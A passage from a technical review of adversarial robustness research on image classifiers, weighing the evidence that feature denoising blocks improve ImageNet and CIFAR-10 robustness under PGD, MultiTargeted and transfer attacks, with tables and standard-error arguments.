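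Other teams used similar ideas. Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in another report titled *CAAD 2018*, trained transformation networks against ten public classifiers and added random noise to the images during training to improve transfer. They report placing second and third in the untargeted track, but GeekPwn's final list gives other team names for those places. Liu, Zhang and Yu (2018), in a third *CAAD 2018* report, came fifth in the targeted track with an iterative attack on six public classifiers.

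All three teams used public ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. Some, such as Inception, ResNet and DenseNet models, had ordinary training. The others were trained with older forms of adversarial training, which used one-step attacks or images crafted on other networks. None of the three reports lists a surrogate trained on multi-step PGD. Attacks generally transfer better between similar networks, so the winning entry may have benefited from being unlike the surrogates.

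### The third-placed defence

Sharma and colleagues considered adversarial training on ImageNet impractical because it required too much computation. Their defence combined five public adversarially trained networks with a preprocessing step that keeps only the two most significant bits of each pixel value. This leaves four brightness levels, each covering 64 of the original values.

The rounding cannot reliably remove a perturbation of up to 32 units, though they expected it to. A change of 32 can push any pixel value from 32 to 223 into a neighbouring level, so an attacker who knew about the rounding could still alter most pixels by a full level. The rounding did help against the momentum attack, which was not designed to counter it.

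Their own transformation network still reduced the defence's accuracy to 2.0%. Adding random noise raised this to 23.8%. The attack tends to make classifiers predict "jigsaw puzzle" whatever the image shows, so they had the defence choose the second most likely class whenever "jigsaw puzzle" came first. This raised accuracy to 42.0%.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they could make the last improvement only because they knew the attack. It was sensible under an all-or-nothing score, where one known weakness can ruin the result, but it did not address other teams' attacks. The team also used the five networks as surrogates in its own targeted attack, and every other competitor had access to them. The defence's final score was 8.6%, far below its accuracy against either attack in the table.

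### The controlled test with 2017 attacks

The competition compared whole systems, so Xie and colleagues ran a separate black-box test to measure what the blocks contributed. They took the five best attacks from the 2017 competition, set ε to 32 and scored each network on the ImageNet validation images with the all-or-nothing rule. Every ResNet-152 variant was adversarially trained in the usual way.

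| Network | All-or-nothing accuracy | Change from plain ResNet-152 (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guided denoiser (2017 winner) | 0.04% | −43.1 |
| Plain ResNet-152 | 43.1% | |
| With four null blocks | 44.1% | +1.0 |
| With four local-filter blocks | 43.6–44.4% | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| With four dot-product non-local blocks | 46.2% | +3.1 |
| With four Gaussian non-local blocks | 46.4% | +3.3 |
| With Gaussian non-local blocks everywhere | 49.5% | +6.4 |

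The guided denoiser classified only about 20 of the 50,000 images (0.04%) correctly under all five attacks. Without two of those attacks, one of which was a transformation network, its accuracy was 13.4%.

Adversarial training accounts for most of the difference between the 2017 winner (0.04%) and the best network here (49.5%). The plain ResNet-152, which has no denoising, closes 87% of that gap.

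The non-local blocks do improve accuracy. The dot-product version beats the null version by 2.1 points with the same number of parameters, and the standard error of this difference is at most about 0.3 points. As in the white-box tests, though, Xie and colleagues report only one training run per network. Higher accuracy on clean images could again explain much of the gain, about 2.1 of the 3.3 points for the four Gaussian blocks.

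The mean, median and bilateral filters did no better than the null block, although all three had beaten it under white-box attack. Xie and colleagues conclude that non-local denoising matters more than local denoising against these attackers. However, a non-local block may also change the network more than a 3×3 filter does, which would make images crafted on ordinary surrogates transfer less well. The black-box test cannot separate this effect from denoising. The white-box tests avoid the problem because the attacker works on the defended network itself.

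Going from four blocks to 50 added another 3.1 points, but this gain could come from the network's added size as much as from filtering. The network starts with about 60 million parameters. Four Gaussian blocks add 11 million, and 50 add about 105 million. Xie and colleagues did not train a control version with 50 null blocks or a comparable number of ordinary layers.

### How much of the win comes from the blocks

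A competition has a clear advantage over a test that researchers run on their own defence, because the attackers are independent and have a reason to win. Kurakin and colleagues consider this a much better simulation of real security. Xie and colleagues could not have tuned their entry to the 48 attacks, and its score of 50.6% is strong evidence that it resisted transferred images far better than most of its rivals.

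The competition result is much weaker evidence for the denoising blocks. The winning team did not submit the same ResNeXt-101 without them, and GeekPwn's announcement gives no details of the runner-up's training, architecture or preprocessing. The 9.8-point lead could come from differences in any of these. As a rough guess, if the blocks added the same 6.4 points to the winning entry as they did to the ResNet-152, it would have scored about 44% without them and still have won.

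The 50.6% in the competition is not directly comparable with the 49.5% in the controlled test. The competition had many more attacks, but its images were probably easier. An ordinary Inception-v3 misclassifies only 3.1% of the development images, whereas a normally trained ResNet-152 misclassifies about 21% of the ImageNet validation images.

The competition also did not test white-box robustness, where the winning entry was less impressive. Xie and colleagues attacked it with random-targeted PGD at ε = 16 and measured 56.0% accuracy at 10 steps, about the same as the ResNet-152 with four blocks. At 100 steps its accuracy fell to 40.4%, 5.1 points below the four-block network and 1.3 points below the plain ResNet-152. They had trained the entry with slightly different settings, so its lower accuracy does not show that adding more blocks is harmful.

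*A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020) reports an independent test of the released models with similar results. After 100 steps of targeted PGD at ε = 16, the attack reached its target class on 31.6% of images for the competition winner, 31.0% for the plain ResNet-152 and 27.7% for the ResNet-152 with four blocks. For each of the three other attacks tested, the success rate against the winner at 100 steps was within 1.3 points of the rate against the plain network. The winner did best against transferred images but was no harder to attack directly than a smaller network with no denoising blocks.

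## Stronger attacks on the released models

Xie and colleagues released three sets of trained weights: the plain ResNet-152, the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks, and the ResNeXt-101 that won CAAD. Other researchers have since attacked these networks in ways the original tests left out. The biggest difference comes from letting the attacker cause any error instead of requiring a randomly chosen class. Under these attacks, the network with four blocks is 7.5% accurate at ε = 16, compared with 42.6% in the original 2,000-step test.

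### Why a random target is a mild test

A random-targeted attack picks its target at random from the 999 wrong classes, most of which look nothing like the image. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so for a photograph of a German shepherd, the target is another breed only about one time in nine. Otherwise, the attacker has to make the classifier label the dog as something else, such as a teapot or a volcano.

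Suppose an attacker could reach k of the 999 wrong classes within the budget. A random target is one of them with probability k/999. If k is 50, a randomly targeted attack reaches its target only about 5% of the time, although an ideal untargeted attack would always succeed.

The test is a little harder than this suggests, because Xie and colleagues count any wrong label as an error. An attack that targets "teapot" may lower the true breed's score so much that another breed scores highest. But the attack finds such errors only by accident, and the usual cross-entropy loss discourages them, because raising the probability of "teapot" lowers that of every other class, including the similar breeds that would be the easiest mistakes.

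### Untargeted attacks at ε = 16

Qin and colleagues attacked both released ResNet-152 networks on the first 1,000 validation images. They replaced the sign of the gradient with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each pixel's step to its recent gradients, because it had consistently given them stronger attacks. Each attack ran for 200 steps, with the step size cut tenfold after 100 steps and again after 150. They repeated each attack from 20 random starting points and counted it as successful if any run succeeded.

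The table gives their results in per cent. The last column is the share of images that the attacker got the model to classify as the randomly chosen target class, so lower is better for the defence.

| Released network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Attacker's success with random targets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain ResNet-152 | 64.1 | 6.3 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-152 with four blocks | 66.8 | 7.5 | 38.0 |

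Both attacks used the same optimiser and the same number of steps and restarts, so the last two columns differ mainly because of the attacker's goal. The attacker could make the network with denoising blocks predict a randomly chosen class on 38.0% of images, but could cause a misclassification on 89% of the images the network had classified correctly.

The change of goal is therefore probably the main reason accuracy fell from 42.6% in the original test to 7.5% here, though the restarts and the better optimiser may account for some of the drop. The 42.6% is a fair measure of resistance to random targets, but it greatly overstates how often the network withstands an attacker who will accept any mistake.

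The network with the blocks is still more accurate by 1.2 percentage points, but that is only 12 images (75 correct against 63). With 1,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The standard error of their difference is at most about 1.2 points, and smaller if the two networks tend to get the same images right, which cannot be determined from the published totals. The result is compatible with a small benefit from the blocks or none. The two-point difference under random targets is no more certain, since its standard error is about 2.2 points if the errors are independent.

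You would also expect a small gap when both networks' accuracy is close to zero. In relative terms, the network with blocks classified 19% more images correctly than the plain one, compared with 9% more in the original 2,000-step test. The untargeted result therefore shows only that 1,000 images are too few to measure the benefit at this budget, not that the benefit shrank.

Qin and colleagues doubt that ε = 16 is a sensible budget. They tested a third network, which they had trained to keep its loss close to linear around each image. Its accuracy on clean images was 51.2%, at least 13 points below the released networks, but its accuracy under untargeted attack was almost the same as theirs, at 6.1%. The changes to the images were plainly visible when this network was attacked. In a photograph of a bobsled, the attack had removed the curb at the side of the track and added faint shapes to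 the white background. If an attacker can erase part of what identifies an object, some of the errors are due more to the size of the budget than to the network. Their comparison also includes versions of both architectures that they retrained at ε = 4.

### The MultiTargeted attack

An untargeted attack can miss errors too. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain how this happens and propose an attack that avoids it. Let z_i be the network's logit for class i and y the true class. Untargeted PGD often maximises the margin loss, which is the gap between the highest wrong logit and the true one. MultiTargeted uses a separate loss for each wrong class t:

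$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y, \qquad\qquad L_t = z_t - z_y$$

The attack runs PGD on L_t for every target class t in turn, instead of drawing one target at random, and succeeds if any run produces a wrong label. Each run is an ordinary targeted attack.

The margin loss can fail because it follows whichever wrong class is highest at the moment, even if that class can never overtake the true one within the budget. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has three classes and a single input. For example, let class 0 be the true class, let δ be a perturbation between −1 and 1, and suppose that

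$$z_1 - z_0 = 0.8\,\delta - 1, \qquad\qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1.2\,\delta - 1$$

Relative to the true class, class 1 scores highest at δ = 1, where it is still 0.2 below. Class 2 scores highest at δ = −1, where it is 0.2 above the true class, so an adversarial example exists, but only at the left end of the range.

The margin loss is the larger of the two differences, so it is V-shaped with its minimum at δ = 0. If PGD starts to the right of zero, class 1 is the higher-scoring wrong class, so the attack moves to δ = 1 and fails. If it starts to the left, class 2 scores higher, so the attack moves to δ = −1 and succeeds. Each random start has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of two restarts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. MultiTargeted uses one of its two runs for each wrong class, and the run for class 2 succeeds from any starting point.

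Gowal and colleagues also give a more extreme case, in which only about 13% of starting points lead towards the class that the attacker can reach, so two restarts of ordinary PGD succeed 25% of the time.

To see how common the problem is, they generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. On inputs where an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one 96.2% of the time. It never failed when an allowed perturbation could produce either wrong class, but it succeeded only 92.4% of the time when just one was possible. With more classes, ordinary PGD again did worse when fewer wrong classes were possible. MultiTargeted found an adversarial example every time.

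For a linear classifier, MultiTargeted provably finds the best perturbation if it has at least one run per wrong class. The proof does not extend to deep networks in general, and the paper constructs cases where ordinary PGD does better. But adversarially trained networks tend to be close to linear around each image, so MultiTargeted should work well on them. The paper's experiments mostly support this. On a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation. On a less linear MNIST network, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger.

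Differences of half a point matter because they are not the same for every defence. Qin and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture at ε = 8. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent. TRADES, in the last row, is a training method that penalises the network for changing its prediction under attack.

| Training method | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted |
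|---|---:|---:|
| Plain adversarial training | 55.3 | 49.8 |
| Local linearity | 55.0 | 52.8 |
| TRADES | 51.7 | 50.5 |

Under MultiTargeted, plain adversarial training drops from first place to last. Ordinary PGD had overstated its accuracy by 5.5 points and that of TRADES by only 1.1. The gap is partly due to computation, since MultiTargeted ran nine times as many attacks per image, but extra PGD restarts would probably not have closed it. When Gowal and colleagues gave ordinary PGD the same amount of computation on CIFAR-10, its results stopped improving, and MultiTargeted with a single restart per target lowered accuracy more than hundreds of PGD restarts did.

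An ordinary untargeted attack can therefore overestimate one defence's robust accuracy by several points more than another's. This difference is enough to create or hide a gap as large as the one between the two released ImageNet networks.

### Whether the blocks still help

Qin and colleagues did not run MultiTargeted on ImageNet, because looping over all classes could take days even on 50 GPUs. With 20 restarts of 200 steps for each of 999 target classes, attacking 1,000 images would take about 4 billion attack steps, nearly as many as Xie and colleagues used to train a network.

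Gowal and colleagues reduced the attack's computation by targeting only the T wrong classes with the highest logits. They compared it with ordinary PGD at ε = 16, tuning PGD for each network and giving it the same total number of steps. They tested both released ResNet-152 networks, on the same 1,000 images as Qin and colleagues, and a third network of their own. MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on all three networks once it had at least two target classes.

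The released network with denoising blocks is more accurate than the plain one under ordinary PGD, but Gowal and colleagues describe the two as on par under the MultiTargeted attack.

These results suggest that the blocks reduce the number of wrong classes that an attacker can make the network predict. Ordinary PGD then gets stuck more often, as in the three-class example, and misses more of the adversarial examples that remain, so the network looks more robust than it is. Gradient obfuscation has a similar effect on the test, but the cause here is different because the gradients towards each individual class can still guide an attack.

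The explanation is plausible, but Gowal and colleagues did not count the reachable classes. They inferred from Xie and colleagues' random-target results that the blocks reduce the number. Qin and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. Because each target is random, the attacker's success rate estimates the average share of wrong classes within reach, which is about 400 of the 999 for the plain network and 380 for the one with blocks. The difference is in the expected direction but small enough that sampling error could account for it. The averages also reveal little about the images that matter most here, where only a handful of classes are within reach and an ordinary attack is likely to miss them.

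"On par" is approximate, because Gowal and colleagues plot the ImageNet accuracies as curves without printing the values, and a sample of 1,000 images is too small to rule out a true advantage of about a point for either network. But the network with blocks is 2.7 points more accurate on clean images, so if the two are equally accurate under attack, it loses slightly more of its correct answers than the network without them.

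In a footnote, Gowal and colleagues say that their result does not necessarily conflict with that of Xie and colleagues, who tested random targets. Both findings can be true. Suppose the blocks cut the number of reachable classes for an image from 50 to 25. The chance of reaching a random target would halve, but an attacker who accepts any error would still succeed. The blocks would improve accuracy under an ideal untargeted attack only if they put every wrong class out of reach for some images, and the MultiTargeted results give no evidence that they do this more often than the plain network does.

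### Other targeted attacks

The advantage under targeted attacks has held up better. In *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested a modified version of PGD by attacking the released networks at ε = 16 on 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs from the 2017 competition, each with a preset target class. Ordinary PGD moves every pixel by the same amount at each step, whereas their version sorts the pixels into 64 levels by gradient size and moves those at higher levels further, while keeping the average step the same.

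The table combines their basic results with those of Qin and colleagues and of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo paper that also tested the competition winner. It gives the attacker's success rate in per cent.

| Targeted attack | Plain ResNet-152 | With four blocks | Reduction (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 ordinary steps (Zhang and colleagues) | 11.2 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 staircase steps (Zhang and colleagues) | 20.2 | 18.2 | 2.0 |
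| 100 PGD steps (Hamiltonian Monte Carlo paper) | 31.0 | 27.7 | 3.3 |
| 200 Adam steps, 20 restarts (Qin and colleagues) | 40.0 | 38.0 | 2.0 |

The blocks lower the success rate by about two or three points in each of these tests, even though the attacks differ greatly in strength and were not all run on the same images. Zhang and colleagues tried six attacks, each with ordinary and staircase steps, and the blocks helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent because they share the same images and the same two networks. Still, the pattern makes it unlikely that the original random-target gain depended on one particular version of PGD.

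The usual attack is also much weaker than the strongest ones. Against the plain network, changing only the size of each pixel's step nearly doubled the success rate, from 11.2% to 20.2%.

The competition winner again did no better than the smaller networks. The attack's success rate against it was 9.6% with ordinary steps, about the same as for the ResNet-152 with four blocks. With staircase steps, the rate rose to 21.4%, slightly higher than for the plain ResNet-152.

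### Tests without a matching plain network

Several other evaluations include a denoising network but no suitable plain network to compare it with. The most extensive, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), attacked eight ImageNet models on 1,000 validation images and plotted accuracy over a range of budgets. The released ResNet-152 with denoising blocks was the most robust under untargeted white-box attacks.

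The other seven models were weak competition, however. One had no defence, and four altered the input image by compressing it, reducing its colour depth or changing it at random. Another was trained on adversarial images generated using other networks, and the last was a ResNet-50 trained with logit pairing. None was an ImageNet network with plain PGD adversarial training. Dong and colleagues treat the result as evidence for PGD adversarial training and do not credit the blocks.

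No single model was the most accurate under every kind of attack. Some black-box attackers send the network many trial images and use its outputs to improve the perturbation. The two defences that randomise the input were usually more accurate against these attacks. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the random outputs, which make it hard for the attacker to estimate a useful direction in which to change the image.

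*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested the denoising ResNet-152 on untargeted adversarial images crafted on other networks. At ε = 20, slightly above the limit used in the network's training, the two attacks compared in the paper succeeded 48.3% and 50.7% of the time. An attacker without access to the network therefore does much less damage than one with access. The paper did not test a ResNet-152 without the denoising blocks, so the results don't show whether the blocks contribute to this robustness.

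AutoAttack would be a useful further test of the released ResNet-152 networks, because it also runs PGD towards several wrong classes separately. None of the evaluations above applied it to them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest result. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-50 labelled "Denoise" has 1.5% accuracy, and a ResNet-50 with PGD adversarial training has 0.2%. This 1.3-point difference cannot be attributed to the denoising blocks, because the paper gives neither the ImageNet perturbation budget nor the training recipes with these figures. The second network is also 12 points more accurate on clean images (74.2% against 62.0%), which suggests that the two were trained quite differently.

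## Retraining with and without the blocks under one recipe

The released networks are a single pair, trained once at ε = 16. Testing whether denoising blocks help more generally requires training new networks with and without them, and few researchers have done this. Qin and colleagues ran the largest independent test and found no gain on ImageNet at ε = 4. Tests on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, have shown gains of less than one point.

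### What a matched comparison has to hold fixed

A matched-recipe comparison trains both networks with the same data, attack, schedule, loss, activation function, normalisation and batch size, then tests them with the same attack on the same images. Several of these settings can change robust accuracy by about as much as the blocks did in the original tests. Xie and Yuille found that using fewer attack steps in training shifted it by about three points, as did changing how batch normalisation works in the last ten epochs. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports that training a ResNet-50 for 200 epochs instead of 100 raised its accuracy on clean images by 2.6 points but lowered its accuracy under 200-step PGD at ε = 4 by 1.8 points.

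Copying the baseline's accuracy from an earlier paper saves computation but can exaggerate a method's gain, as Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show. Under the MultiTargeted attack at ε = 8, a network trained with their method reached 51.1%, while the network published by Mądry and colleagues reached 44.5%, a gap of 6.6 points. When Qin and colleagues retrained the baseline with a newer learning-rate schedule and the same activation function as their own network, it reached 48.8%, which reduced the gap to 2.3 points.

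Xie and colleagues' original ablation is a matched comparison, with null and bottleneck blocks as extra controls. However, they were testing their own blocks and adversarially trained each network only once. Researchers often develop a recipe and a module together, so the recipe may unintentionally suit networks with the module better than the baseline.

### The ResNet-152 pair at ε = 4

Qin and colleagues trained a plain ResNet-152 and one with denoising blocks as baselines for their own training method. Both used 30 PGD steps at ε = 4 and softplus activations, a smooth alternative to ReLU. They tested both with the same attacks and on the same 1,000 images as the released networks. The table gives the results in per cent.

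| Retrained ResNet-152 | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Attacker's success with random targets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 69.2 | 39.7 | 0.5 |
| With denoising blocks | 69.7 | 38.9 | 0.4 |

The two networks are probably well matched, but this is not fully documented. Qin and colleagues say they recreated both networks and list the same number of attack steps for each. They do not give a separate training schedule for the denoising network or say which filter it used.

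The plain network did slightly better under attack, but the gap of 0.8 points amounts to only eight images. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap is not evidence that the blocks do harm.

The size of the benefit this test could have missed depends on how often the two networks disagree. If exactly one of them was right on 150 of the 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the blocks runs from −3.2 to +1.6 points. The interval would include a three-point gain only if they disagreed on at least about 380 images. Two networks with unrelated errors would disagree on about 480, and these two probably disagree much less often because they have nearly the same architecture and training. A three-point gain at this budget is therefore unlikely, but a one-point gain is quite possible. The interval also leaves out random variation between training runs,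 since Qin and colleagues report only one run of each network.

### Why the results differ from the original gain

The original experiment and the retraining differ in at least five ways.

| | Xie and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ε in training and testing | 16 | 4 |
| Activation function | ReLU | Softplus |
| Attacker's goal in the test | One random class | Any wrong class |
| Longest attack | 2,000 steps from one start | 200 steps from each of 20 starts |
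| Test images | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Effect of the blocks on robust accuracy | +3.4 points | −0.8 points |

The attacker's goal could explain much of the discrepancy. Gowal and colleagues found that the two released networks performed about equally well under the MultiTargeted attack, although the one with blocks resists random targets better. The networks were not retrained, so neither ε nor the activation function can explain why the results differ between the two attacks. Random targets are almost useless for comparing the ε = 4 networks, because the attacker reached the target class on only five images for one network and four for the other.

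The attacker's goal may not be the whole explanation, though, because the blocks' benefit on clean images also shrank. On the same 1,000 images before any attack, the released network with blocks was 2.7 points more accurate than the plain one, but the difference was only 0.5 points for the retrained pair. Sampling error could account for some of this drop, but the attacker's goal in the test cannot account for any of it, so any real drop must come from training.

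The smaller budget is one possible explanation. If the blocks work by removing noise, a weaker attack leaves them less to remove. They might instead help the network cope with attacked images that look very different from clean ones, a problem that also seems to shrink with ε. Xie and Yuille found that mixing clean images into the training data ruined robustness at ε = 16 but not at ε = 8. They suggest that the two kinds of image are more alike at smaller budgets, so one network can represent both more easily.

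It is less likely that the ResNet-152 already has all the capacity it needs at ε = 4. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, going from a ResNet-50 to a ResNet-152 with ReLU raised robust accuracy at ε = 4 from 33.0% to 39.4%. Network size therefore still matters at this budget, although the experiment does not show how much a ResNet-152 would gain from extra layers.

The activation function could also have removed the benefit. Qin and colleagues did not train the denoising network with ReLU, but they compared the two activations for other defences on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentage accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack at ε = 8 for networks with the same architecture.

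| Training method | ReLU | Softplus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| TRADES | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Advantage of TRADES | 4.0 | 0.7 |

Softplus improved plain adversarial training by 2.9 points but did not improve TRADES, which removed most of TRADES's advantage. Denoising blocks might likewise fix a weakness that softplus already fixes. The blocks were also designed for ReLU networks, where many activations are exactly zero. Softplus turns an input of zero into about 0.69, so the denoising filter receives quite different feature maps.

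Researchers could narrow this down with the least compute by running the untargeted attack on the released pair and the retrained pair, which requires no training. Using all 50,000 validation images would reduce the standard error of each comparison to about 0.3 points or less. At 200 steps and 20 starts, this would take 200 million attack steps per network, twice as many as the original 2,000-step test. If the blocks made no difference in either pair, the attacker's goal would be enough to explain the lost robustness gain.

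If the blocks helped only at ε = 16, the next step would be to train two more pairs, one at ε = 4 with ReLU and one at ε = 16 with softplus. Together with the existing pairs, these would separate the effect of the budget from that of the activation function. Ideally, researchers would train every network several times, but that would take a lot of compute. Qin and colleagues' plain adversarial training took 36 hours on 128 Google TPU cores.

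### Tests on CIFAR-10

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran the clearest matched test on CIFAR-10 in *When NAS Meets Robustness*. CIFAR-10 has 32×32 images in ten classes, so adversarial training takes far less compute than on ImageNet. They were mainly looking for robust architectures and added denoising blocks to check whether the benefits would combine. All networks were trained with 7-step PGD and the same hyperparameters, then attacked with 100-step PGD at ε = 8. The table gives accuracy in per cent. RobNet-large is a densely connected network found by their search.

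| Network | Clean images | 100-step PGD |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 78.4 | 45.1 |
| ResNet-18 with denoising blocks | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| RobNet-large | 78.6 | 49.2 |
| RobNet-large with denoising blocks | 84.0 | 50.0 |

The blocks raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points in both networks. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each difference is at most 0.7 points, so neither gain is strong evidence by itself, though two gains of the same size are somewhat more convincing. RobNet gained more than the ResNet-18 only on clean images, where its accuracy rose by 5.5 points compared with 0.4, so Guo and colleagues' conclusion that RobNet makes better use of the blocks holds only for those images. The 5.5-point gain is surprisingly large given that both networks used the same kind of block, and it needs a repeat run before anyone relies on it.

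Ma and Lian (2022), in *An Effective Fusion Method to Enhance the Robustness of CNN*, added a module with a mean filter, a 1×1 convolution and a residual connection to CIFS, a network that suppresses channels unrelated to the correct class. Under 100-step PGD, the module raised accuracy from 50.2% to 50.6% with a 10-step training attack and lowered it from 51.2% to 50.9% with a 20-step one. These changes look like chance because they are small and in opposite directions.

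Ma and Lian did better by multiplying the filtered map by the original features. This version beat plain CIFS by 0.7 points after 10-step training and 0.6 after 20-step training. They also tried both versions in a ResNet-18 but had no plain ResNet-18 for comparison, so those results do not show whether filtering helped.

Architecture search offers weaker evidence. In *Anti-Bandit Neural Architecture Search for Model Defense*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) let an algorithm choose among nine operations, including a non-local denoising block, for each connection in a network. The algorithm repeatedly picks one operation per connection, trains the resulting network adversarially for one epoch and credits the network's accuracy to each of its operations. It periodically discards the least promising operation for each connection. On CIFAR-10, it tended to keep pooling, denoising blocks and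 Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges.

Networks with denoising blocks did well in the search, but some of their accuracy could have come from the rest of the network. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the final network without the blocks. They compared it with published results for a wide ResNet, and the final network's lead fell from 8.7 points under 7-step PGD to 4.7 under 20-step PGD.

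The table brings the comparisons together.

| Test | Images | Baseline retrained | AutoAttack | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet, ε = 16 | Yes | No | +3.4 |
| Qin and colleagues | ImageNet, ε = 4 | Yes | No | −0.8 |
| Guo and colleagues, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Yes | No | +0.7 |
| Guo and colleagues, RobNet-large | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Yes | No | +0.7 |
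| Ma and Lian, 10-step training | CIFAR-10, ε not stated for PGD | Yes | No | +0.4 |
| Ma and Lian, 20-step training | CIFAR-10, ε not stated for PGD | Yes | No | −0.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | No | No | Not measured |

Every measured change is smaller than one point, except in the inventors' own test. None of the tests used AutoAttack, which appeared only in 2020. This matters for such small gains because ordinary PGD can overestimate one defence's robustness by several points more than another's.

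### Conflicting results for another attention module

Researchers have tested squeeze-and-excitation (SE) blocks more often than denoising blocks in robust networks. An SE block averages each channel over the whole feature map, passes the averages through a small network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting weight. Like a non-local block, it lets the whole image influence every position, but it does not filter the positions individually.

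Results for SE blocks conflict. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) recommends adding an extra skip connection around the SE block for CIFAR-10, because the standard block reduced robustness. *Robust Principles* (2023) found that the standard block clearly improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD in an ImageNet ResNet-50. It suggests that the conflict comes from the reduction ratio, which sets how much the block compresses the channel averages. A ratio of 4 worked well, while ratios above 32 left a CIFAR-10 network less robust than the baseline.

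*RobArch* also found a benefit on ImageNet, even after removing parameters elsewhere to make room for the SE blocks. But *EasyRobust* (2025) reports that adding SE to a ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.34 points. Whether an attention module appears to help may therefore depend on a single design setting, the dataset or the test attack. The few existing tests of denoising blocks cover only a small part of the range of these conditions.

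### How much other changes achieve

Other changes to training and architecture have produced larger gains than the denoising blocks, including at ε = 4. All figures in the table are percentage accuracies under white-box attack.

| Change | Network and ε | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Local linearity penalty (Qin and colleagues) | ResNet-152, ε = 4 | Untargeted, 200 steps, 20 starts | 39.7 | 47.0 |
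| ReLU to SiLU (*Smooth Adversarial Training*) | ResNet-50, ε = 4 | PGD, 200 steps | 33.0 | 42.3 |
| ReLU to SiLU (*Smooth Adversarial Training*) | ResNet-152, ε = 4 | PGD, 200 steps | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| 152 to 638 layers (Xie and Yuille) | ResNet, ε = 16 | Random-targeted PGD, 2,000 steps | 42.2 | 46.7 |

The local linearity penalty is Qin and colleagues' own method. For each image x, it measures how far the loss L can depart from a straight-line prediction within the budget:

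$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\right|$$

For any allowed perturbation δ, it follows that

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)|\le|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

If both terms on the right are small, an attack can therefore raise the loss only a little. Training penalises γ and the gradient term, which is evaluated at the perturbation where the linear approximation is least accurate. Because a nearly linear loss is easy to search, two attack steps per batch are enough, and training took 7 hours instead of the 36 for plain adversarial training.

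The 7.3-point gain is more than three times the largest plausible standard error. With the penalty on γ alone, accuracy was only 41.3%, so the gradient term is needed. The comparison is imperfect because Qin and colleagues tuned the penalty weights and gradually increased ε during the first 20 epochs of training with the penalty. The method also had no advantage over the released networks at ε = 16, which is further evidence that a gain at one budget may not carry over to another.

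Smooth activations help instead by improving the gradients used in training. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, which gives poor gradients to both the attack and the optimiser. *Smooth Adversarial Training* demonstrates this by training a ResNet-50 with ReLU in the forward pass and the slope of a smooth function in the backward pass. Robust accuracy rose from 33.0% to 36.9%, even though the finished network still uses ordinary ReLU. Better gradients alone therefore added 3.9 points, slightly more than the original gain from denoising blocks.

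Replacing ReLU in both passes raised accuracy further, to 38.7% with a sharper version of softplus and 42.3% with SiLU, which multiplies each input by its sigmoid. SiLU also raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points. These networks trained on one-step attacks, so the gains might be smaller with a stronger training attack. The results were less consistent on CIFAR-10, where, under AutoAttack, softplus added 2.3 points but SiLU made the network less robust than ReLU did.

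Normalisation can matter about as much as the blocks did in the original tests. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 and a version designed to work without batch normalisation, both on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Under a faster, two-attack version of AutoAttack at ε = 8, accuracy was 6.2% for the ResNet-50 and 9.4% for the version without batch normalisation. They also trained a smaller network without batch normalisation three times, and its accuracy under the same attack had a standard deviation of 0.09 points. This suggests that repeated training could detect quite small effects, although variation between runs may be larger for networks with higher robust accuracy.

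Xie and Yuille's study of network depth gives the closest comparison with the original denoising result, because it used the same public code, training attack and test. Going from 338 to 638 layers still raised accuracy against the 2,000-step attack by 2.1 points. Cihang Xie led both studies, but the depth study apparently left out the denoising blocks, since it describes the deeper networks only as having more residual blocks, and its starting accuracy, before the change to batch normalisation, is the plain ResNet-152's 39.2%. Its results therefore do not show whether the blocks would still help a much deeper network.

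## Later modules that filter feature maps in robust classifiers

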